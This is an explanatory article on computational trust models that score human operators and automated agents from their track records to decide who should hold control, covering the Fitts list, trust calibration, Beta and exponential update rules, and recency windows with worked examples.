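# Computational trust models for predicting human and machine performance and allocating control

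## The problem: who should be in control, the person or the machine?

Computational trust models are programs that estimate how well each person or machine able to do a task is likely to perform. Each estimate is a number called a trust value, which the program raises after good outcomes and lowers after bad ones. When a person and a machine can both do the same work, comparing their trust values is one way to decide which should be in control. Research on these models draws on human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics and artificial intelligence, and much of it is aimed at aviation, air traffic control or military operations.

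*Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (Van Maanen, 2010) describes an experiment with simulated drone footage. Two people at separate computers watch video of 98 areas on a map, two areas at a time, and decide whether ground troops should attack each area, help it or leave it alone. They add up what they see in each area, counting 2 for a tank, 1 for a rebel, −1 for a civilian and −2 for a car. A high total means attack, a low one means help, and a total near zero means leave the area alone. Both people and an automatic classifier commit to an answer. Each person then sees all the answers and picks one to follow, after which the correct answer appears.

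Without the colleague, the case has three roles. The operator is the human who can do the task. The automated agent, here the classifier, is the machine that can do it instead. The supervisor decides whose judgement to use, a decision known as control allocation. A supervisor can be a person or a program, and the drone experiment had both. In the basic version, each participant was both operator and supervisor, first judging the footage and then choosing whose judgement to use. In another version, a program estimated how far the participant's trust in each source differed from what the record justified, and made the choice itself once the difference became too large.

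Letting either the operator or the program allocate control has drawbacks. Choosing between two answers gives the operator extra work, and van Maanen and his co-authors point out that a naval officer in an alarming situation has no time to divide up the work. But a program that switches control at the wrong moment interrupts and surprises people, who may then stop using it. Some researchers leave the choice to the user. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) follows people who repeatedly swap roles with an AI on their own initiative during a single task.

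### From fixed lists to allocation during the work

The older approach is to decide who controls what when the system is designed. Its best-known form is the Fitts list, eleven statements that the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published in a 1951 report on air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces it in full. According to the list, humans were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns of light or sound, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines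 do better and leave the rest to the human.

Fitts and his co-authors, however, compared humans only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The drone task shows why that warning was justified. Counting tanks on video requires perceiving patterns of light, so anyone following the 1951 list would give the task to the human, however well the classifier had performed.

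The list has problems besides its age. It does not account for fatigue, learning or differences between individuals, and it gives no way to assign tasks that people and machines do equally well. De Winter and Dodou quote the systems engineer William Rouse, who asked in 1994 why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could often do it acceptably. That question led to the distinction between static allocation of function, which fixes the division of labour in advance, and dynamic allocation, which changes it during the work.

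Van Maanen gives two reasons to change who is in control. The situation may change, making different subtasks urgent, or the state of the person or machine may change, as when the person becomes overloaded. The drone experiment included both kinds of change. Halfway through, the experimenters camouflaged the objects and put more of them in each area. They also set the classifier's accuracy at 75% and then 85% in the easy half, and at 65% and then 75% in the hard half. A supervisor who chose either the person or the machine at the start, based on average performance, could have been wrong for long stretches.

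Trust is only one of the signals that can trigger a change in who does a task. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that move work to the robot when a person's posture becomes unsafe or their fatigue passes a limit. Other systems use trust directly. One reassigns a subtask whenever the human's trust in the robot, or the robot's trust in the human, falls below a threshold. Another learns what a person can do from the outcomes of their tasks, then gives each new task to whichever party is expected to earn the higher reward.

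A deeper objection applies to the old lists and to these newer systems alike. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so that one can simply stand in for the other. Bringing in a machine, they argued, changes what the human is good and bad at, often in ways nobody expected. De Winter and Dodou defend the list all the same: the comparison at its heart, automate if the machine surpasses the human, captures the most important regularity in how automation happens, and many of the finer-grained replacements have only been through laboratory tests. (Fitts's report is still the first reference in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on the very kind of allocation the list left out.)

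Allocating control by trust value still compares the person with the machine, as Fitts did, but replaces his fixed list with a score that is updated as they work, so the comparison does not go out of date. It does not answer Dekker and Woods's objection, because an operator who earned a high score while doing the work may perform differently after an hour of watching a machine do it.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

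*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose if the agent fails. The agent can be a person or a machine. An operator who has just seen the drone classifier make a mistake may doubt its next classification. That doubt is a loss of trust, whether or not the operator accepts the classification.

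The main rival definition, from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. That is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the two by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. So an operator with one fixed opinion of the classifier might follow its advice to leave an area alone but refuse its advice to attack. Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude suits a trust value better, because a record of past successes doesn't show the stakes of the next decision.

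Trustworthiness is a property of the party being judged. Lee and See equate the trustworthiness of automation with its capability. The drone classifier was right 80% of the time on average in the easy half and 70% in the hard half, regardless of what anyone believed about it. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024) treat trust as one party's perception of another's trustworthiness in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*. They also warn that trustworthiness can include more than skill. On an assembly line, only ability may matter, while a search-and-rescue team may face moral decisions that require integrity. Counting right and wrong answers measures ability but not integrity.

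Reliance is the act of using a party's answer or leaving that party in control. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use this case to illustrate misuse, meaning inappropriate reliance on automation. They illustrate the opposite failure, disuse, with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may fully trust a machine and still not use it because engaging it would take too long. Estimates of trust based on logs of button presses will therefore sometimes be wrong.

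Calibration is the match between trust and what the party can actually do. For a numerical trust value, it is the agreement between that value and the success rate that follows. A value of 0.8 is well calibrated if the classifier gets about 80 of the next 100 areas right. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use driving to illustrate too much trust and too little. Letting someone drive who lacks the skill may result in a crash, while refusing a capable driver means everybody has to walk.

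A supervisor who means to move control during the work needs trust that has both good calibration and good resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A program that gave the drone classifier a constant 0.75 would be almost exactly right on average over the whole session, but it would be too low in the easy half and too high in the hard half, and it would never signal that anything had changed.

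### Whose trust, and a model of what?

Artificial trust is the machine counterpart of a person's trust, an estimate that a machine computes about a human or another machine. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot helping someone lay a table. If the person keeps dropping dishes, the robot's trust in them for that job falls, and it might offer to carry the plates and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. The field is still young. Of the 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023 that their search found, Vinanzi and colleagues kept 101 that offered a mathematical model of this sort and tested it in an experiment.

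A machine can also estimate how much a person trusts it. Much of the confusion in the literature starts here, because a program may then hold two numbers about the same party that are both called trust. A performance model estimates how reliable the party is, while a belief model reproduces how much a particular person trusts the party, even when that trust is mistaken. Van Maanen calls them prescriptive and descriptive models. A performance model needs only data on events in the task, but a belief model also needs data on the person's behaviour.

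A model of the classifier's performance and a model of the operator's belief about that performance should give different estimates whenever the operator is mistaken. If an operator still distrusts the classifier because of one memorable blunder, long after its record has recovered, a good belief model will still give a low estimate even though a good performance model's estimate has risen again.

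The drone experiment measured that disagreement by subtracting the performance model's estimate from the belief model's. If the belief model estimates a participant's trust in the classifier at 0.9 and the performance model estimates the classifier's performance at 0.7, the difference of +0.2 counts as over-trust, while a negative difference counts as under-trust. Because both numbers are estimates, apparent over-trust may only mean that the performance model is out of date.

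Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, give a reason for a supervisor to consider the team's trust ratings as well as the performance model's prediction. The teammate best suited to a function may have a low rating from the rest of the team, and it may then be preferable to pick the next most suitable one. Whether that is wise depends on how much performance the team gives up for acceptance, which cannot be determined from a single trust value.

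### When the approach applies

Van Maanen, writing with Tomas Klos and Kees van Dongen, sets three conditions for this kind of support:

- It is not obvious whether the human or the machine performs better, so both opinions are worth having.
- Both can produce a solution, and either solution can replace the other, even if they differ in method and quality.
- Feedback on outcomes arrives, in sufficient supply to estimate how well each party performs.

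A guessing game from the same thesis meets all of them. On each of 101 trials, the operator and a decision aid both predict which of three numbers will come next. The operator decides whose prediction to use, and then the correct number appears. The experimenters set the aid's accuracy at about 70%, close to the accuracy they expected from the operators, so that the choice between the two would not be trivial.

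A computer is clearly better than a person at multiplying two large numbers. Almost anyone would leave the task to the computer, so a running score would not help decide who should do it.

In the simulated maze where Baber and colleagues tested their ideas, some agents cannot substitute for others. Red squares hold tokens that a specialised collector can pick up, but the same squares are traps for other agents. Only the collector can gather the tokens, so there is no decision to make about who does it, however well the others have performed elsewhere.

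Feedback is the condition most likely to fail outside the laboratory. In the drone experiment, the correct answer appeared after every area, but in the field, if the decision is to leave an area alone, quite possibly nobody will ever check it. Van Maanen and his co-authors concede that real feedback is often late, inaccurate or incomplete. In both laboratory tasks, the human and the machine also each answer before anyone chooses between them, so every trial produces an outcome for both. When control really passes from one to the other, as with an autopilot, only the party in control produces outcomes, and the trust value for the other is based on increasingly old evidence.

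Van Maanen and his co-authors suggest that even when a whole task does not meet the conditions, important subtasks generally do. This is plausible for work that divides neatly into separate judgements, but they do not test it.

Even when all the conditions hold, a trust value might be useful for three purposes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. Does the number predict performance? This is a matter of comparing trust values with later success rates, and nobody's opinion of the machine comes into it.
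2. Does it predict a person's reliance? John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments in the 1990s, which linked people's use of automation to their trust in it and their confidence in themselves, bear on this question. A model can do well here by copying people's mistakes.
3. Does acting on it help the team? A supervisor with accurate numbers may still gain little if the operator would have chosen correctly anyway, or if the switching itself does harm, and in the drone experiment neither form of support produced a statistically significant overall improvement.

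## Turning experiences into a trust value

A program computes a trust value by scoring each outcome as an experience, then combining the experiences into one number. Both steps involve choices, so two programs that use the same observations of an operator and an automated agent can differ on whether the operator or the agent deserves more trust.

### From an outcome to an experience

An experience is one observed outcome of a party's work, scored as positive, negative or something in between. Whoever judges the outcome has to know what the right one would have been. In the model that van Maanen and Kees van Dongen proposed in 2005, the judge compares what the operator or machine did with what an imaginary "infallible agent" would have done. Each judge has their own idea of the infallible agent, so an operator who has misunderstood the task may count the machine's correct answers as errors.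 Judges may also misremember what a party did.

The drone experiment and the guessing game left little room for dispute, because the computer showed the correct answer after every trial. One answer can produce several experiences. In the guessing game, Van Maanen's program used it to score four, two each for the operator and the decision aid, based on whether they had predicted the right number and whether they had made the right choice about whose prediction to follow.

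Scores are less dependable when the parties rate each other. In *The Beta Reputation System*, a paper on rating online traders, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a proposal for groups of AI agents that share a memory, guards against this by changing an agent's trust value only after an outside adjudicator has ruled on the outcome. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) lets language models that are negotiating with one another judge each other, but each model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code turns the counts into trust values.

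The simplest scale has two points, success and failure. Many models use a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for a neutral experience. The program in the drone experiment recorded penalties of 0 for a good experience, 0.5 for a neutral one and 1 for a poor one.

Jøsang and Ismail split each rating into positive and negative evidence. For a rating E between −1 and 1 with weight w, the positive part is w(1 + E)/2 and the negative part is w(1 − E)/2. A rating of 0.5 with a weight of 1 adds 0.75 to the positive evidence and 0.25 to the negative. The weight can reflect what was at stake, so that many trivial sales do not raise a trader's reputation much. A supervisor could likewise give a decision to attack more weight than a decision to leave an area alone.

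Neutral experiences are hard to score. Foo and Renz (2007), in *Experience and Trust*, assume that a neutral experience leaves trust unchanged, but they doubt that this is always right. If a party's work was good for a long time and has been neutral since, its trustworthiness may well have declined. Jøsang and Ismail's scheme distinguishes mixed outcomes from unjudged ones, which a single score of 0 would not. A mixed outcome adds half a unit each to the positive and negative evidence, while an unjudged outcome adds nothing to either.

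### Whole histories and single steps

*Formal Analysis of Models for the Dynamics of Trust Based on Experiences* (Jonker and Treur, 1999) sets out a framework that covers any rule for turning experiences into trust. A trust evolution function takes a party's whole history of experiences and returns a trust value for each moment. A trust update function takes the current trust value and one new experience, and returns the next value. A supervisor would usually prefer an update function during the work, since it avoids rereading the whole record after every trial. Trust values must have an order, but they need not be numbers. They could be four levels: unconditional distrust, conditional distrust, conditional trust and unconditional trust.

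The framework also defines properties that a rule may have. One is independence from the future, which means that if two histories are the same up to a certain trial, their trust values must be the same up to that trial, even if the histories differ later. A smoothed curve breaks this requirement. Suppose an analyst sets the trust value at trial 5 to the share of successes in trials 3 to 7. That may be a sensible way to graph a finished session, but a supervisor at trial 5 couldn't calculate the value because it depends on trials that haven't happened yet.

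Jonker and Treur's basic result is that an evolution function has an equivalent update function if and only if it does not depend on future experiences. Foo and Renz showed that this follows from an older theorem in mathematical systems theory, which studies "black boxes" that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. Their version makes explicit that the program must store everything about the past that could affect later values, and one trust value may not be enough.

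A rule that reports the share of successes is independent of the future, but it can't be updated from the old value alone. For example, a value of 0.6 could come from 3 successes in 5 trials or from 6 in 10. After another success, the new value would be 4/6, or 0.67, in the first case and 7/11, or 0.64, in the second. The program therefore has to store and update the number of successes and the number of failures.

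Another property is monotonicity. If one history is at least as good as another on every trial, its trust value must be at least as high. Foo and Renz remark that a party whose work swings between neutral and excellent may seem erratic, and therefore unreliable. A rule that rewarded consistency could violate monotonicity by giving this party less trust than one whose work was always neutral, even though the erratic party did as well or better on every trial.

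Most rules in use are monotonic, but monotonicity ranks two histories only when one is at least as good as the other on every trial. If the operator did better on trial 1 and the agent did better on trial 5, a monotonic rule could give either party the higher trust value.

### Three rules

Van Maanen and van Dongen's 2005 model uses the share correct, which is one minus the number of errors divided by the length of the record:

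T = 1 − errors / trials

An error here is a difference between the party's sequence of actions and the infallible agent's, so the trust value depends on how one counts differences. In their example, the correct sequence is actions 1, 2, 3, 4, and the party performs 1, 3, 2, 4. Comparing the sequences position by position gives two errors and a trust value of 0.5, while counting the swap as one error gives 0.75. They attribute the lower count to the Levenshtein distance, a standard measure of how many edits turn one string into another, but that measure normally counts a swap as two edits. For separate judgements, such as classifying areas on a map, comparing position by position is the natural choice.

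The share correct is extreme when the record is short. One success gives a trust value of 1, and one failure gives 0.

The Beta rule avoids this by starting from probability theory. Suppose that a party has a fixed but unknown chance θ of succeeding on each trial, and that the trials do not affect one another. The probability of a particular record with u successes and v failures is then θᵘ(1 − θ)ᵛ. Before any evidence arrives, treat all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives a curve over the possible values of θ whose height is proportional to that same expression. The curve is a Beta distribution, and its mean serves as the trust value:

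T = (u + 1) / (u + v + 2)

The area under θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ between 0 and 1 is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The mean is the area for a = u + 1 and b = v divided by the area for a = u and b = v, which simplifies to (u + 1)/(u + v + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a mean of 8/10, or 0.8. The formula also works with fractions, so u and v can be totals of the positive and negative parts of graded ratings.

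The Beta model represents a party's behaviour with a single probability that never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). This strong assumption does not fit an operator who is getting tired or a classifier whose targets have just put on camouflage.

The exponential rule gives recent experiences more weight. It mixes the old trust value with the newest experience:

T(t) = λT(t − 1) + (1 − λ)(E(t) + 1)/2

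Here E(t) is the experience on trial t, between −1 and 1. The term (E(t) + 1)/2 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, so a success counts as 1, a neutral experience as 0.5 and a failure as 0. The discount factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old trust value kept at each update. With λ = 0.8, the latest trial has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on.

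Anyone copying the rule from van Maanen's thesis should check the sign. The thesis codes a positive experience as +1 but prints 1 − (E + 1)/2 where the formula above has (E + 1)/2, so trust would fall after every success unless +1 stood for a bad outcome. The program listing in the same chapter adds the average penalty directly to the trust value, so trust would rise after errors if penalties were coded as the chapter describes.

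Under the exponential rule, a mildly positive experience can also lower trust. This violates another property that Van Maanen mentions from Jonker and Treur's framework, positive trust extension, which requires that a positive experience not reduce trust. The rule meets this requirement when every experience is a plain success or failure, but not always when experiences are graded. For example, if trust is 0.9 and an experience has E = 0.4, the new value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. The drop is reasonable if the number estimates average quality, since the latest piece of work was below the party's usual standard, but it would be strange if the number were a running tally of goodwill.

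### One record of ten trials

Suppose that an operator and an automated agent each complete ten trials, with S for a success and F for a failure:

- Operator: S S S S F S S F F F
- Agent: F S F S S F S S S F

The table gives the trust values after each trial. The exponential rule uses λ = 0.8 and starts at 0.5.

| Trial | Operator | Share correct | Beta mean | Exponential | Agent | Share correct | Beta mean | Exponential |
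|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | S | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | F | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | S | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.68 | S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 3 | S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | F | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 4 | S | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 | S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | F | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | S | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 6 | S | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 | F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
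| 7 | S | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 | S | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 8 | F | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 | S | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 9 | F | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.49 | S | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 10 | F | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.39 | F | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Both parties finish with six successes, so each has a share correct of 0.60 and a Beta mean of 7/12, or 0.583. The exponential rule, however, gives the operator 0.39 and the agent 0.60. The operator's value was 0.767 after trial 7, and each of the three failures that followed multiplied it by 0.8, taking it to 0.614, 0.491 and 0.393.

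For the first seven trials, all three rules give the operator the higher trust value. After trial 8, the exponential rule puts the agent ahead, while the share correct and the Beta mean are still higher for the operator. All three rules are monotonic, but they can disagree because the operator did better on some trials (1, 3 and 6) and the agent on others (5, 8 and 9).

The disagreement comes from the order of the outcomes. The share correct and the Beta mean depend only on the number of successes, so each gives just 11 different values across the 1,024 possible records of ten outcomes. The exponential rule with λ = 0.8 gives each record a different value.

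Whether the order of the trials should matter depends on whether the operator's chance of success has changed. If it stayed at 0.6, the order carries no information, and 0.39 is too low because it gives too much weight to bad luck. If the operator has become tired, 0.58 is too high. Ten trials are too few to tell which is true. An operator with a constant 0.6 chance of success would fail all of the last three trials about 6% of the time, so those failures are unusual but don't prove a change.

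### Six of ten and 600 of 1,000

Six successes in ten trials give a Beta mean of 0.583, and 600 in 1,000 give 0.600. A supervisor that used only the means would treat the two records almost alike, though the second contains a hundred times as much evidence. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, make the same point by comparing one good outcome in two with 100 in 200.

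A program that uses the Beta rule still has a record of how much evidence is behind a trust value, because it stores the counts, which determine the whole curve as well as its mean. After 6 successes in 10 trials, the middle 95% of the curve runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. After 600 in 1,000, it runs from about 0.57 to 0.63. The exponential rule produces no such curve, so its value of 0.60 for the agent would look the same after ten trials or ten thousand.

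Wang and colleagues condense the shape of the curve into a second number, which they call certainty. With no evidence the curve is flat, with a height of 1 everywhere. As evidence arrives, it rises above 1 around the likely values of θ and drops below 1 elsewhere. Certainty is the area between the curve and the flat line where the curve is higher. Writing f(θ) for the height of the curve, this is

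c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(θ) − 1| dθ

Certainty grows with the amount of evidence and shrinks when the evidence conflicts. It is about 0.45 for 6 successes in 10 trials, about 0.91 for 600 in 1,000, and about 0.72 for 10 in 10. A supervisor could use it to set aside any party with too short a record, however good that record looks.

Another option is to build caution into the trust value. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* uses the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the record, instead of the share correct. The trust value is then 0.31 for 6 correct out of 10 and 0.57 for 600 out of 1,000. An untested party therefore has to build a record before it can score well, which suits a supervisor who would rather turn down a good newcomer than rely on a bad one.

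The choice of interval matters when records are short. The textbook interval is the share correct plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After ten successes in ten trials, it has zero width, which would mean the party is certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on measuring the performance of language models, tested such intervals in simulations where the true success rate was known. With few test questions, the textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have, while Wilson intervals and intervals taken from a Bayesian curve contained it as often as they should have.

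These measures of certainty all still assume a fixed chance of success. If an operator has 1,000 recorded trials but has changed since most of them took place, the curve will be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### The starting value

A program needs a starting trust value, but the share of correct trials is undefined before the first trial because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Van Maanen and van Dongen start with indirect evidence, such as the party's reputation, which the first outcome then replaces entirely.

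The starting value affects the result for longer under the other two rules. Under the Beta rule, the two imaginary trials make up a sixth of the evidence after ten real ones and almost none of it after 1,000. Under the exponential rule with λ = 0.8, the starting value still has a weight of about 0.11 after ten trials, so starting the operator at 1 instead of 0.5 would raise the final value from 0.39 to 0.45.

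Trust usually starts at 0.5, as it does in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Van Maanen chose 1/3 for the guessing game, because a player who picks one of three numbers at random will be right a third of the time. To get this starting value, the program adds one imaginary success and two imaginary failures, which changes the mean to (u + 1)/(u + v + 3). Six successes in ten trials then give 7/13, or 0.54. A starting value of 1/3 was low for the decision aid, which was right about 70% of the time.

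A low starting value makes little difference when both parties have equally long records, because it lowers both trust values together, but it matters when one party is new. If a software update replaces the agent and resets its trust value to 0.5, the new version, before doing any work, will outrank an operator whose trust value has settled at 0.45 over a long record.

*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying how well people's trust in AI systems matches what the systems can do, sets the starting trust value with a questionnaire. It averages a person's answers about trust in general and about the particular setting, then classes the result as low, medium or high. It assigns less uncertainty to higher classes, from 0.5 for low trust to 0.15 for high trust. The questionnaire also includes items on privacy concerns and aversion to risk. The scoring does not reverse these items, apparently by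 mistake, so more worried people start with a higher trust value.

### Is this trust, or only reliability?

All three rules estimate how often a party succeeds. A fair objection is that this is reliability, which engineers measured long before anyone called it trust, and that the word "trust" implies more than a success rate.

Van Maanen and van Dongen write that people's trust does not simply go up and down with good and bad experiences, because people also ask what caused them. Hearsay also affects trust. In an experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, until they heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were. People also tend to react more strongly to bad experiences than to good ones, so *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models a person's trust in a robot with a version of the Beta rule that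 weights successes and failures separately. If each failure counted double, six successes and four failures would give a trust value of 7/16, or 0.44, instead of 0.58.

For a performance model, though, the objection is mostly to the word "trust". Wang and colleagues treat one party's trust in another as a prediction that the other will deliver a good outcome, and a supervisor choosing between an operator and an agent needs that kind of prediction. Including gossip about false alarms would make it less accurate. The objection is stronger against a belief model, which will fail if it leaves out the other things that shape a person's trust.

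Even as a prediction, a count of outcomes can leave out incentives that a thoughtful person would notice. Wang and colleagues assume that a party's trustworthiness does not depend on the rewards or penalties it faces. The men with the fake painting did not fit that assumption, because they made honest sales to profit from a dishonest one.

The cause of a failure also matters for prediction. If the operator's last three failures happened because a camera had fogged up, and somebody has now cleaned it, 0.39 and even 0.58 are probably too low as predictions for the next trial. Van Maanen and van Dongen account for this by letting the judge adjust the penalty for an error to the party's workload and the difficulty of the task. The trust value then depends on the judge's explanation of each failure as well as on the outcomes, so a judge who readily makes excuses for one party will overestimate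 that party.

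## Recency windows: how much of the past should count?

Scores go out of date even when the judge is fair. An operator who learned the task last month is better now than the early record suggests, while an operator six hours into a shift may be worse. A software update can change an automated agent's error rate. Conditions can also change, as they did halfway through the drone experiment. The share correct and the plain Beta mean don't account for these changes because they give old and new results equal weight.

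Some changes also reverse. Fatigue builds up over hours and mostly goes away with sleep, so Monday morning's record may predict Tuesday morning's performance better than the more recent record from Monday evening. A rule that weights records only by age will miss this. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) studies how to choose between forecasting models when the data keep changing, but leaves such regular patterns for future work.

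### Hard windows and discount factors

A recency window is the set of most recent experiences that count towards a trust value. A hard window gives the last n trials full weight and drops everything older. The exponential rule instead uses a discount factor λ, so a trial k steps back has λᵏ times the weight of the latest one.

After a sudden change in a party's ability, discounting with λ = 0.8 reduces the weight of old evidence faster at first than a hard window of nine trials, but keeps some of it for longer. Under discounting, a share λᵏ of the old value remains after k trials. The hard window drops old evidence at a steady rate and has none left after nine trials. After three trials, old evidence has 51% of the weight under discounting and 67% under the hard window. After nine trials, it still has 13% under discounting.

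A hard window also leaves the trust value unchanged after a new failure if an old failure drops out at the same time. With a window of four, for example, the agent in the ten-trial record has a trust value of 3/4 after trial 9. It then fails trial 10, but its value stays at 3/4 because the failure on trial 6 drops out. A program with a hard window must also store the last n outcomes, whereas the exponential rule needs only the current value.

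### Noise against delay

Short windows give noisy estimates. If a party succeeds with probability p on each trial, its success rate over n trials has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving this error takes four times as many trials, so a hard window would take four times as long to drop all the trials from before a sudden change.

The same calculation works for discounting. The variance of a weighted average is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. Under the exponential rule the weights are (1 − λ)λᵏ, and over a long record their squares add up to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), compared with 1/n for n equal weights. The exponential estimate is therefore as noisy as an average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) equally weighted trials, which is called its effective sample size.

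| Discount factor | Effective sample size | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Trials until less than 10% of the old value remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.15 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.11 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.07 | 45 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.05 | 114 |

If a party changes gradually, there is a best window length. Suppose its success rate moves by Δ per trial. The average over the last n trials then lags behind the current rate by about (n − 1)Δ/2. Squaring the lag, adding the squared standard error and minimising the total gives roughly

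n = (2p(1 − p)/Δ²)^(1/3)

For an operator near 0.7 who loses one percentage point per trial, the best window is about 16 trials. If the loss is a tenth of a point per trial, it is about 75. Han and colleagues derive the same scaling for bounded drift in general. As the drift per trial, Δ, decreases, the best window grows as Δ^(−2/3), while the error shrinks only as Δ^(1/3). Even with the best window, the trust value for the operator losing a point per trial would typically be off by about 0.14.

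In the drone experiment, the classifier went through four accuracy settings over 98 areas, so each setting lasted about 24 areas if the stretches were equal. At 75% accuracy, the standard error of an estimate from 24 areas is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the step from 75% to 85%. Even a window as long as a whole setting therefore could not reliably distinguish those two accuracies.

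### How many trials would settle it?

Over the last four trials of the ten-trial record, the operator scores 1 of 4 and the agent 3 of 4. The gap of 0.5 looks like a good reason to hand over control. Its standard error, however, is

√(0.25 × 0.75/4 + 0.75 × 0.25/4) = 0.31

so the gap is only 1.6 standard errors wide. If both parties had an even chance on every trial, a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up 29% of the time.

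If the two success rates stayed at 0.25 and 0.75, about 12 trials each would be a more realistic requirement than the six implied by the formula, which is unreliable for such short records. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the same successes at least as unevenly, gives 13% for 2 of 8 against 6 of 8, and 4% for 3 of 12 against 9 of 12.

Most real gaps are smaller. A supervisor needs about 80 trials from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 0.60 and 0.80, at the usual 5% significance level. For 0.70 against 0.80 it takes about 290 trials each, and for 0.75 against 0.80 about 1,100. The operator may well have changed again before the supervisor has collected that many. But choosing the wrong party does less harm when the gap is small, since a gap of 0.05 means one fewer success in every 20 trials on average.

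If both parties answer every trial, the supervisor can also compare them trial by trial. Only trials on which exactly one of them succeeds show a difference. The last four trials include two of these, trials 8 and 9, and the agent won both. This is very weak evidence, because if the parties were equally likely to win each such trial, the same party would win both half the time. The chance of the same party winning all of six such trials would be 3%.

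Han and colleagues compare two models in a similar way, applying the window to the difference between the two models' errors rather than to each model's errors separately. This could help a supervisor a good deal. If camouflage lowers both parties' success rates by the same amount, the gap between the rates doesn't change, so the supervisor can use a long window to estimate the gap but would need a short one to estimate either rate.

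### Forgetting in the Beta model

Jøsang and Ismail add forgetting to the Beta rule by shrinking the stored evidence before each new rating arrives:

u ← λu + new positive evidence

v ← λv + new negative evidence

They call λ a forgetting factor and use "discounting" to mean giving less weight to ratings from people with poor reputations. In one of their examples, a party receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Its trust values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows.

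| Discount factor | Trust after 25 good ratings | Bad ratings needed to go below 0.5 | Trust after 25 bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.96 | 26 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 (last rating only) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

Faster forgetting makes the trust value respond sooner but keeps it nearer 0.5. The total evidence cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), so the two imaginary trials in the Beta rule always have some influence. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* uses a factor of 0.9, which limits the evidence to ten trials' worth and keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12. An agent that was right 95% of the time would have an average trust value of about 0.88, however long its record. The exponential rule does not have this bias, so its value would settle around 0.95.

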